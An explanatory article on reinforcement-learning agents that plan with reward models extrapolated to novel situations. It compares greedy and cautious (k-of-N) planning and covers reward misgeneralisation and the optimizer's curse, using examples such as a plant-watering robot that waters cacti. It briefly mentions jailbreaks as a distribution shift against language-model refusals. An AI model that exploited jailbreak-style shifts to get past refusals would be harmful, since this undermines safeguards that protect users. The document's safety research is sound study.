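# Cautious and greedy planning with an extrapolated reward model in novel situations

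## Acting on rewards learned from limited data

A self-driving car that learned to drive on dry roads meets a snow-covered road for the first time. The road is more dangerous than the ones it learned on, because tyres grip it less, and it looks unlike any road the car has driven on. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a general problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback.

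A person who had never seen snow would probably slow down. The car will do so only if its designers or its training gave it that habit. It estimates how good each manoeuvre is from dry-road experience, and it also produces estimates for snowy roads, which may be right. Greedy planning treats these estimates as correct and looks for the best course of action on that basis, while cautious planning allows for the ways in which they may be wrong.

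### Rewards, returns and reward models

Reinforcement learning models an agent interacting with an environment. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as a self-driving car's speed, position and camera images. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each available action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A car might receive +1 for each hundred metres of progress and −100 for a collision. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

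A single reward matters less than the total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. That sum is the return, and many versions of it discount rewards that arrive later:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts for 8.1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the problem reduces to a single decision. Because chance affects what happens, the agent compares policies by their expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

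All of this assumes a source of rewards, which is often missing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, give the example of a household robot that waters plants. Its owners or a moisture sensor can tell it when it has done well, but the owners go away and a sensor in every pot may cost too much. The robot must still water the plants, so it has to generalize from those whose rewards it saw to those whose rewards it did not see.

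A reward model does the carrying over. It is a function, written r̂, that takes a state and an action and predicts the reward. Engineers commonly fit it by regression. They collect n examples, each made up of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and the reward rᵢ that followed, and adjust the function's parameters to make the mean squared error small:

(1/n) Σ (r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ)²

If the model predicts 5 where the recorded reward was 4, that example adds 1 to the sum, while a prediction of 7 would add 9. When r̂ is a neural network, the usual way to fit it is stochastic gradient descent, which measures the error on a few examples at a time and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

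The sum includes only recorded examples. If the data contain no snowy roads, two networks can make the same predictions for every dry road, differ by any amount on snowy ones, and have the same error. Both will still produce a prediction for snow, because a network returns a number for any input in the right format. A prediction for a situation unlike those in the data is an extrapolated reward. For Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the fundamental problem with extrapolation is that several reward models typically match the known rewards but differ elsewhere, even within a restricted class of models.

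### When no more rewards arrive

A bad extrapolation matters less if the agent can discover and correct it. Under continual learning, the agent keeps receiving rewards while in use. A car that took a snowy bend too fast would receive a low reward and, if it survived, could adjust. In the train-and-deploy setting, the agent receives rewards only during training and does not adapt once in use. It may still use its existing reward model to plan in a new situation, but its experience there will not correct the model, so it will treat snowy roads the same way however many it encounters.

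Mohammedalamen and colleagues study train-and-deploy because they consider it the most common approach for current AI systems. They are interested in zero-shot behaviour, which is how the agent responds to something new before it receives any feedback about it. They define no reward function for the new situations and judge the agent's conduct there qualitatively. Although this design fits the setting well, it can show whether an agent acted cautiously but not how much reward its caution gained or lost.

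They also consider only uncertainty about rewards, not about where actions lead. Their opening example does not quite fit this restriction, since snow changes how a car responds to its brakes as well as how bad it would be to skid. The simplification makes the problem tractable, but we can infer little from the results about an agent that also misjudges where its actions lead.

### Familiar and novel situations

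A situation is familiar if the reward model's data represent it, and novel if they do not. The data can represent a situation without containing it exactly, so a dry street that the car has never driven down is familiar if the data include many similar streets. Novelty also depends on the agent's own history. Snow is ordinary in Edmonton but novel to a car that trained in Phoenix. An action can also be novel, even in familiar surroundings. Mohammedalamen and colleagues apply the term to combinations of state, action and next state, so driving on a well-known road at a speed the car has never tried would count. Dividing situations into familiar and novel is a modelling simplification, because real cases such as frost, wet leaves or a dusting of sand can fall in between.

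Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. It can occur without any new situations. For example, a self-driving car trained where it rains one day in ten faces a shift when it is used where it rains every other day, even though it has seen rain before. The difficult shifts introduce situations that the training data don't cover.

In his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, UC Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut argues that many safety failures come from shifts of this sort. He cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital. He also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because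 it could not recognise a person crossing outside a normal crosswalk. Some shifts are deliberate, as when people try to get past a language model's refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts that differ from those it learned to refuse. Plaut attributes other failures to faults that were already present in training, which nobody noticed or which the developers accepted.

Plaut thinks broader training can't eliminate the problem, because no training set can cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and because the world changes, so an agent may meet something that did not exist when it was trained. A better learning algorithm can't always fill the gap either, since the data may not determine the answer. He describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and one day finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral,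 and all three are compatible with the robot's training. He concedes that its designers could add vases to the data, but some other object would then raise the same problem. The argument convincingly shows that some ambiguity will always remain, but not how often an agent will encounter it or how much harm a wrong guess will do.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The agent's uncertainty about the vase and the snow is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Someone about to roll a fair die has aleatoric uncertainty about which number will come up, and studying earlier rolls will not reduce it. If the die may be loaded, they are also uncertain about the probabilities themselves. This additional uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred rolls would remove most of it.

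An agent can guard against one kind of uncertainty and remain exposed to the other. If every action has a fixed reward, there is no randomness to guard against, so a method built to withstand aleatoric uncertainty behaves no differently from one that simply extrapolates, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out. The car's trouble with snow is mainly epistemic. It might have an exact estimate of how often tyres burst but no basis for estimating the reward for driving on a snow-covered road.

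*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty often depends on the chosen model. What one model treats as irreducible noise, a richer model may be able to learn as structure. If a camera tracked the die's spin as it left the hand, for example, some of what had counted as chance would count as missing knowledge.

A second refinement applies to the snow car. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition fails if the extra data are of the same kind as before. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and data can come from two regions. Every observation in the first region is a fair coin flip independent of the bit, while every observation in the second equals the bit. Uncertainty about the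 bit is purely a lack of knowledge, but if all the training data come from the first region, even a million examples do not reduce it. A single observation from the second region removes it.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples of the same kind can remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. The car may learn nothing about snow from another million miles of dry road. Sampling the right data only rarely does not help much either. If each drive independently has a one in ten thousand chance of meeting snow, a set of a thousand drives has about a 90% chance of containing none.

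### What "greedy" means here

The word "greedy" has other meanings in computer science, which can cause confusion. A greedy algorithm takes whichever next step looks best without looking further ahead. For example, a greedy route-finder might take the shortest road out of each junction and end up on a long detour. In trial-and-error learning, an agent acts greedily when it always picks the action it currently estimates to be best, instead of exploring other actions to see whether they are better.

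A greedy planner with a reward model can look ahead as far as its computing power allows. It will take a first step that sacrifices immediate reward if the model predicts a large enough reward later. It is greedy in that it follows the policy that would be optimal if r̂ were the true reward function, making no allowance for error in the estimates.

Exploration has little benefit for an agent in the train-and-deploy setting, because the agent receives no reward during deployment that would show whether an experiment worked. The usual reason to try an action of uncertain value is that the result can improve the agent's later choices, and this no longer applies once the agent has stopped learning.

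### A robot at an unfamiliar floor

In an invented example, a delivery robot learned its rewards in buildings with carpet and tile. On the way to a room, it comes to a corridor with a glossy black floor, unlike any in its data. It can take route A, which is short and crosses the black floor, take route B, which is long and follows carpeted corridors, or wait (option C). The robot knows where each option leads and how long it takes, but not the reward for crossing the black floor.

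Suppose the robot's designers have fitted five reward models to its data, and that all five fit equally well. The table gives the return each model predicts for each option.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short route, unfamiliar floor | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −9 |
| B: long route, familiar floor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

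The models agree about B and C because the data include carpeted corridors and waiting, but they disagree about A. Four of them predict about the same reward for the black floor as for an ordinary one, so the short route scores highest. The fifth predicts a heavy loss, which would be correct if the floor were, for example, wet resin. The disagreement is epistemic, and of the persistent kind that Young describes, because more trips over carpet would not reduce it.

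The proportion of optimistic models in the table depends on how the designers produced them, so it does not give four-to-one odds that the floor is safe. The five models are only a few of the very many that would fit the same data, and the robot has no data on how often black floors are safe.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling, borrowing the term from Parisi and colleagues, call a problem with partly hidden rewards "unsolvable" when no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. The robot's problem is unsolvable in this sense, since A is best if any of the first four models is right and B is best if the fifth is. The robot must still decide whether to act on its best estimate of each route or give extra weight to the possibility that the fifth model is right. A greedy agent that relied on the average prediction would take the short route, and a sufficiently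 cautious one would go round.

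## The greedy policy and why it is the baseline

A greedy agent plans with one reward function, but the delivery robot has five that fit its data equally well. Its route can depend on which one it uses, or on whether it blends them.

### Planning as if the estimate were true

Mohammedalamen and colleagues write Optim(r̂) for the greedy policy that plans with the reward model r̂. Let q(s, a) be the expected return, under the rewards r̂ predicts, from taking action a in state s and following Optim(r̂) afterwards. In every state, Optim(r̂) takes the action with the largest q(s, a) and breaks ties using an arbitrary ordering of the actions.

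The definition looks circular, because q depends on the policy that it defines. A planner gets round this by successive approximation. It starts with any guess V(s) at the return available from each state, then repeatedly replaces the guess:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r̂(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ]

Each round multiplies the largest error in V by γ or less, so the guesses converge when γ is below 1. V then accounts for the future rewards that r̂ predicts, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead.

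Stopping the rounds early loses little return. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that if V is within ε of the correct value in every state, acting on it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) of return. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 18ε, and more rounds make ε as small as the designer likes. But the correct value here is defined by the planner's own reward function, r̂, so more rounds reduce planning error without correcting errors in r̂.

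When γ is 0, Optim(r̂) picks the action with the highest predicted reward. *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function* (2011) applies the same short-sighted rule to problems where future rewards matter, and examines the conditions under which it is still optimal.

### One reward function from many

In Bayesian terms, an agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible reward function, and uses data to update it to a posterior, or belief. Computing this belief exactly is usually infeasible for neural networks, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues use an ensemble and treat each network as a draw from the belief. Ordinary planning algorithms accept only one reward function, so a greedy agent has to reduce the belief to one, which it can do in several ways.

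The simplest agent fits one network and plans with it. Four of the robot's five networks favour route A and one favours route B, so if it planned with only one, its route would depend on that network's random initialization. Planning with one draw from the belief is much the same if each network is treated as a draw. In trial-and-error learning, this method is called Thompson sampling, and the agent takes repeated draws, acts on each one and learns from the result. A deployed agent that receives no rewards can't learn this way, so drawing only makes its choice random.

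An agent can also plan on the mean of the belief. The five predictions for route A average (10 + 9 + 8 + 7 − 9)/5 = 5, against 4 for route B, so the robot crosses the black floor. If the fifth model predicted −20 instead of −9, the mean for A would fall to 2.8 and the robot would go round. It would do the same for any prediction below −14. Greedy planning on a mean can therefore avoid a danger that most of the models miss, if one of them predicts a large enough loss.

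A robot that plans on the most probable reward function ignores the size of the possible loss. Suppose the designers had grounds to give the fifth model a probability of 18% and the other four 20.5% each, and that the fifth again predicts −20. The four optimistic models tie for most probable and all favour A, so the robot takes A. The probability-weighted mean for A is about 3.4, so a robot that plans on the mean takes B.

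An agent that plans on the mean can even choose an action that it would not choose using any single model. In one of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' tasks, the agent sees a handwritten digit and either names it, for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or asks for help, for a guaranteed reward of 0.25. If the image instead shows a shoe, ten networks might each predict a reward of 0.7 for naming a different digit and 0 for naming any of the other nine. An agent using any one of these networks would name a digit. The mean prediction for every digit is only 0.07, so an agent that plans on the mean asks for help.

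### Averaging returns and averaging rewards

Planning on the mean has a justification that the other versions lack. Let d(s, a) be the number of times a policy can expect to take action a in state s, where an occasion t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The policy's expected return is then

J = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. The counts d depend on the policy and on how the environment responds, but not on the rewards. If the agent knows how the environment responds, J is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

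E[ Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ] = Σ d(s, a) E[ r(s, a) ]

The left side is the policy's return averaged over every reward function the agent considers possible. The right side is its return under the mean reward function. The two are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

Suppose the robot crosses the black floor now and has an even chance of crossing it again one step later. With γ at 0.9, the expected number of discounted crossings is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. If a crossing is worth either 2 or −4, with equal probability, the expected return is either 2.9 or −5.8, which averages to −1.45. A single calculation with the mean reward of −1 also gives −1.45. Both crossings must be worth the same amount, but this doesn't affect the average.

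*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) proves the identity for continuous state spaces, adapting Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 result for finite ones. The proof assumes bounded rewards, and either a γ below 1 or a limit on the length of the task, so that returns stay finite. The paper needs the identity because its method predicts rewards from human behaviour by minimising squared error. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, and the identity implies that a risk-neutral planner needs only the mean from its belief about the reward.

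The proof that the method reaches the mean of the belief assumes that the labelled states cover the whole state space. Without that coverage, even a well-fitted network can differ widely from the mean of an ensemble in novel situations, so a single network may not supply the mean of the belief.

*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) uses similar reasoning to compare greedy and pessimistic policies in one-step decisions. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, averaged over the possible reward parameters and the datasets that could arise. In each situation the greedy action has the highest mean reward, and averaging over situations and datasets preserves that ranking, so no policy, including the pessimistic one, has a smaller average shortfall than the greedy policy.

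A risk-neutral Bayesian who knows the dynamics and will learn nothing more therefore plans greedily using the mean reward. Anyone who prefers a cautious policy has to drop at least one of these assumptions.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The agent may not know how the environment responds to its actions. It then can't plan with average transition probabilities the way it can with average rewards, because return is not linear in those probabilities. For example, suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on an icy road and nothing once it slides off. If it stays on with probability p at each step, its expected return is 1/(1 − γp). With γ at 0.9, that is 10 if p is 1 and about 1.8 if p is 0.5. If both values of p are equally likely, the expected return is 5.9, but planning with the average p of 0.75 gives only 3.1. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower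 bounds* (2011) defines the best policy under a belief about both rewards and dynamics, and notes that finding it is generally intractable. The agent avoids this difficulty if it knows the dynamics.

If the agent keeps learning, its actions also have value as experiments, which planning on the mean leaves out. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) connects optimism about untested actions with efficient exploration when feedback arrives, and pessimism with a worst-case guarantee when it does not. The identity supports only part of this advice. Without feedback, the reason for optimism disappears, but a risk-neutral agent then plans on the mean rather than on a lower estimate, so pessimism needs a further reason.

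Risk aversion is one such reason. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes a policy's expected return under each possible model and applies a utility function to each result before averaging. A linear utility function changes nothing. If the function counts losses double, the robot's route A scores (10 + 9 + 8 + 7 − 18)/5 = 3.2, and route B wins with 4. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the plain average over the posterior with a risk measure, a rule that can give bad cases more weight. An agent using either method can start from the same belief as a greedy agent and still choose differently.

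Finally, the agent's belief may be wrong. The result about average shortfall assumes that the true reward parameters are drawn from the agent's prior. The robot's five models do not give real odds that the floor is safe, so planning on their unweighted average is justified only if the agent has some other reason to weight them equally.

### What a comparison with the greedy policy isolates

To find out what caution contributes, an experimenter needs to compare the cautious agent with one that is otherwise the same. Optim(r̂) nearly meets this requirement, since it has the same data, the same kind of reward model and the same knowledge of the environment, but makes no allowance for error.

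The greedy policy also represents common practice. Q-learning estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that both rely on extrapolated guesses when they use neural networks or similar function approximators.

A cautious ensemble uses many models and gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones, and either difference from a single network could change the agent's behaviour. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' k-of-N method draws N reward models and optimises for the average of the k worst. With 10-of-10, the agent averages over all the models without risk aversion, while 1-of-10 adds risk aversion by optimising for the worst model alone. Their figure for Optim(r̂) is the average score of 2,000 policies, each greedy for its own network, rather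 than the score of one policy that is greedy for the average of the 2,000 networks.

The table gives their results on ordinary handwritten digits when the networks were trained on 600 images, 1% of the training set, with some noise in the rewards. The 1-of-10 row comes from runs where the worst model was picked separately for each image.

| Policy | Averages over models | Risk-averse | Correct label | Asked for help |
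|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optim(r̂) | no | no | 89.4% | 1.2% |
| 10-of-10 | yes | no | 96.1% | 0.3% |
| 1-of-10 | yes | yes | 89.8% | 4.5% |

Without the 10-of-10 row, caution would seem to do no harm on familiar images. The row shows that averaging raises accuracy by almost seven percentage points and risk aversion then lowers it by more than six. The extra requests for help, worth a quarter of a point each, make up for only about one point of that loss. On novel images, too, the effect of averaging could be mistaken for the effect of caution, because averaging alone can make an agent ask for help.

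Not every experiment includes all three policies. The same authors' driving simulation compares policies from 1-of-20 to 20-of-20, with no single-network baseline. Its 20-of-20 policy follows the ensemble's average reward function, which favours speed because the training data clearly reward fast driving and contain no obstacles on the road.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering experiment has the opposite gap, because it compares 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 with a policy that plans on one reward model but omits 10-of-10. Their cautious policies watered ordinary plants in the monitored half of the room about 1.3 times as often as the baseline. The agent had plenty of reward data about those plants, which left little uncertainty to be cautious about, so the increase probably came from averaging or the different method of optimisation. Part of the difference on unfamiliar plants may have the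 same cause.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also designed a task whose rewards help to separate risk aversion from averaging. The agent must name a digit a from 0 to 9, and earns a + 1 if it is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. An agent with no idea which digit is correct has a one in ten chance with any answer, so its expected reward is

(a + 1)/10 − (9/10) × (a + 2)/9 = −1/10

for every a. The possible gain rises from 1 to 10 and the possible loss from 2/9 to 11/9, but the mean stays the same. A risk-neutral agent making an even guess is indifferent between the answers, and a risk-averse one prefers low numbers. A steady preference for low numbers on pictures of shoes is thus fairly good evidence of risk aversion, as long as the ensemble's average predictions are close to an even guess.

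They exclude Bayesian reinforcement learning as a baseline, arguing that their tasks are deterministic and fully observable. That reason is unconvincing, because a Bayesian agent can also be uncertain about the reward function. The omission does little harm, though, because the linearity identity implies that 10-of-10 already approximates a risk-neutral Bayesian agent.

### Stronger baselines

A critic could still call this baseline too weak, because few engineers would put a plain greedy agent in a dangerous setting without safeguards. The objection is fair if the claim is that cautious planning is the best way to make agents safe. It is weaker against the narrower claim that allowing for error changes what an agent does, because Optim(r̂) and a risk-neutral ensemble are the right comparisons for that claim.

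One common safeguard is a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that the agent can fall back on an action its designers know to be safe. Better training can improve these detectors considerably. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi et al., 2024) compares its training method with an earlier one, Outlier Exposure, on two standard sets of small photographs. At a true positive rate of 95%, it reports 58.1% fewer false positives than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 and 6.3% fewer on the simpler CIFAR-10.

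In the first digit task, asking for help is an obvious fallback, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues concede that building in this knowledge would be easy and effective. They did not include a detector in the comparison, so the task can show that an agent finds the help action without a designer pointing it out, but not that it uses the action better than a detector would.

The other tasks make a detector harder to use. When the agent can only name digits, it has no designated safe action to fall back on. In another version, asking for help gives a reward of 1/20 when help is available and −11/9 when it is not, the same as the worst wrong answer. An agent that asked for help whenever its detector fired would do terribly when no help was available. Designers could add an exception, but only if they foresaw the problem. A safe fallback can also be wasteful. If the delivery robot stopped at every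 unfamiliar floor, it would get 0 for waiting, although it could have taken a familiar route worth 4.

Another safeguard is KL regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy. It requires a reference policy that behaves acceptably in the new situation, and sometimes there is none. Schwarzer and colleagues learn rewards from gestures that only indicate a goal and from demonstrations that aim at the wrong place, so keeping their agent close to that behaviour would not be useful. When their reward data did not cover regions the agent might explore, the learned reward function sometimes had false peaks the agent could exploit. They suggest keeping the agent near states with reward labels, or collecting new labels for the states it visits.

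The driving simulation has a reference policy, but it would be a poor guide. The car trained with obstacles only beside the road and learned to drive at full speed. A penalty for departing from that policy would discourage it from slowing down when an obstacle appeared in its lane.

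## How reward estimates go wrong outside their data, and why maximising makes it worse

The preference for speed in the driving simulation is an example of reward misgeneralisation, in which a reward model is accurate in familiar situations and wrong in novel ones. Misgeneralisation does harm when the data don't determine a reward, the fitting method assigns it a wrong value, and the planner acts on that value. A greedy planner is especially vulnerable because it searches for high predicted rewards, and some of the highest are overestimates.

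### Many reward functions fit the same data

Plaut's coffee robot has no data about vases, so three reward functions that give −10, 0 and +1 for breaking one have the same error on its data. Suppose the quickest way to reach the mugs knocks a vase over, and reaching around it takes slightly longer, which reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that plans with the first function reaches around the vase. A robot that plans with either of the others breaks it, and with the second it does so only to avoid losing 0.1. So a planner can choose a harmful action even if the reward model assigns the action no positive reward, as long as the model omits the penalty.

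The data can also leave open which feature of a familiar situation earned the reward. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot could learn to avoid laptops, or to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but they lead to different behaviour when the robot has to carry coffee past a camera, or a book past a laptop.

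Each further unknown multiplies the possibilities. If breaking each of ten unfamiliar objects could be good, bad or neutral, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations fit the data equally well.

### What the fitting method fills in

A fitting method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well, determines which reward function it learns. Suppose a robot earned a reward of 1 for driving at 10 km/h, 2 at 20 and 3 at 30. A straight line through these points predicts a reward of 10 at 100 km/h. A method that copies the nearest example predicts 3, and one that returns to the average far from its data predicts 2. All three match the recorded rewards, but none of their predictions reflects the harm of hitting a door at 100 km/h.

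Neural networks often resemble the third method. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training targets. They tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, and trained a small classifier to tell the test inputs from the training ones. The networks' predictions were closer to the constant when the classifier could separate the two more easily. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in a network's later layers, so that the fixed terms the network adds regardless of the input dominate the result.

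This drift can help or harm a reward model. In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, the network predicts rewards, which are +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the predicted reward for choosing any label drifts towards 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a greedy agent whose predictions have drifted all the way will abstain. But if a robot's data consist mostly of successful waterings, the average reward for watering is positive, and the same drift would make the robot more likely to water things it does not recognise.

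Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people find by searching for inputs that fool the network. A planner that compares many options by predicted reward does a weaker version of this search, so the reassuring average pattern may not hold for the options it picks.

Reward models for text can show the opposite pattern. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which scores varied substantially more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which gives a planner more extreme scores to choose from. In another experiment it covers, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to about 65.7% when the researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. It seems unsafe to assume either pattern for a new model without testing it.

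A model's design also affects how well it extrapolates, and tests on familiar data can understate the difference. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of value model, which predict the return to come rather than a single reward. On the mathematics problems used in training, a generative critic, which produces its estimate as text, had a modestly lower squared error than a conventional one. On harder competition problems, its error was less than half that of the conventional critic. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that an explicit reward model, which has a dedicated output for the score, is more robust to changes of wording than an implicit one, which derives the score from the probability that a language model gives to the text. The implicit model can do better under some other shifts.

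Extending rewards to new objects also requires a way to judge similarity, and Amin and colleagues show how much the result depends on which one is used. Their robot learns to pack a paintbrush for an art class and then encounters new objects. The closest match is a dish scrubber by appearance and a toothbrush by name. A person would pack modelling clay, which resembles the paintbrush in neither way. The researchers' method leaves the reward model unchanged and asks a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, and then to match each new object to a familiar one that serves the same purpose.

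They tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, and measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two robot movements a person would prefer. Matching by purpose beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on the two harder ones. The researchers chose the purposes and gave the language model written descriptions of the objects, so the test was easier than a real kitchen would be. The method adds knowledge that the reward data lack, but it still extrapolates. The language model can infer a purpose that is too broad or too narrow, and the method has no way to abstain when it is uncertain.

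A reward that does not depend on appearance avoids some of these problems. *RoboScape-R* (2025) plots several kinds of robot reward along a successful movement in an unfamiliar scene. A rule based on the simulator's physical state still gave sensible rewards because the new objects did not affect it, but a module trained without data from that scene gave meaningless ones. One movement is weak evidence, and such rules are seldom available outside a simulator.

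### Plants and cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling built a small simulated world to study misgeneralisation. A plant-watering robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid. It earns +1 for watering a plant that is fully or partly dry, −1 for watering one that is already wet, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can observe these rewards only in the left half of the room. When both halves contained only ordinary plants, its reward model generalised well to the right half.

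They then added four cacti to the right half, which also held four ordinary plants. The left half held four ordinary plants and no cacti. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never observes this penalty because cacti grow only where it receives no rewards. Cacti and plants look different to the robot, which sees each object as three on-off channels, 1, 1, 0 for a plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. Over ten training runs, it nevertheless watered cacti at about the same rate as plants.

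This could happen because the first two channels are both on for every plant in the left half, so a model that relies on either one fits the observed rewards. Of the two, only the first distinguishes a cactus from a plant, so a model that relies on the second would predict a reward of +1 for watering a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling do not report which channels their networks used, but they found that the model predicted similar rewards for watering cacti and plants.

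The experiment's design also helps to show that the fault lay in the reward model. Lack of practice in the right half does not explain the robot's behaviour, because its policy trained there, using the reward model's predictions in place of real rewards. The robot did what its reward model predicted would earn high reward. The model's error on cacti also stayed high throughout training, while its error on plants fell almost to zero in both halves.

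Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure what they call overgeneralisation with a ratio:

overgeneralisation = (mean squared error where rewards are unobserved) / (mean squared error where rewards are observed)

They interpret a ratio near 1 as good generalisation and a much larger one as a failure to generalise. The ratio was 1.004 with ordinary plants in both halves and exceeded 2.05 billion with cacti.

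That number is much less informative about cacti than it seems, because it also depends on the model's error in the observed half. Suppose the error in the unobserved half is 0.2. If the error in the observed half is 0.01, the ratio is 20. If further training reduces the observed error to one ten-billionth, the ratio becomes 2 billion, although the model is no worse on cacti and the robot may behave as before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that their ratio keeps growing as the model becomes more accurate on observed rewards. They report it as 2.05 × 10⁹ ± 6.83 × 10¹³, so the margin of uncertainty is more than 30,000 times the ratio itself.

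The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that is equally bad everywhere scores 1. The error on cacti in units of reward and the number of cacti watered would both be more informative. The watering rate is the stronger evidence here because it shows that the error was large enough to change what the robot did.

### How the search for high rewards finds errors

The robot needed only one kind of wrong estimate to go astray. Most planners compare many options, and the comparison itself favours overestimates.

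Suppose an agent has a familiar, safe option worth 0.84, which it values correctly. It also has ten novel options that are all worth 0, and its estimate for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, but each has a 20% chance of exceeding 0.84. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one novel option looks better than the safe one 89% of the time. A greedy agent then takes an option worth nothing. Its average reward is about 0.09, compared with 0.84 if it always took the safe option.

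The agent would make this mistake 20% of the time with one novel option and almost 99% of the time with twenty. A more thorough search therefore makes the agent worse off, even though no individual estimate is less accurate.

The winning estimate also tends to grow with more options. The largest of two independent standard normal errors averages 0.56, the largest of three 0.85, and the largest of ten 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave these figures in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), an article on business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces part of it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The curse is that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

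A maximising planner picks the option with the highest estimate. That option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the best option, the one with the highest true value, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the picked option's overestimate averages zero or more.

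*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) connects this with auctions for items worth the same to everyone, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most. Murphy describes the same bias in Q-learning. In his example, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or go on to a state with many actions, whose rewards vary randomly around −0.1. After a few tries, some of these actions will have given high rewards by luck, so the agent may go on when it should stop. It can correct the mistake by trying the actions more times, but a deployed agent that receives no rewards can't do this.

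Errors are often not independent, which makes the problem smaller. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only 50% of the time and the average disappointment is zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses an idealised model that divides outcomes into groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards in different groups. If the errors in the ten-option example followed this pattern, the chance of a mistake would be 20% with all ten options in one group, 36% with two groups and 89% with ten. The number of independent ways to be wrong therefore matters more than the number of options. For example, a robot choosing among a thousand routes across the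 same black floor has made only one guess about the floor.

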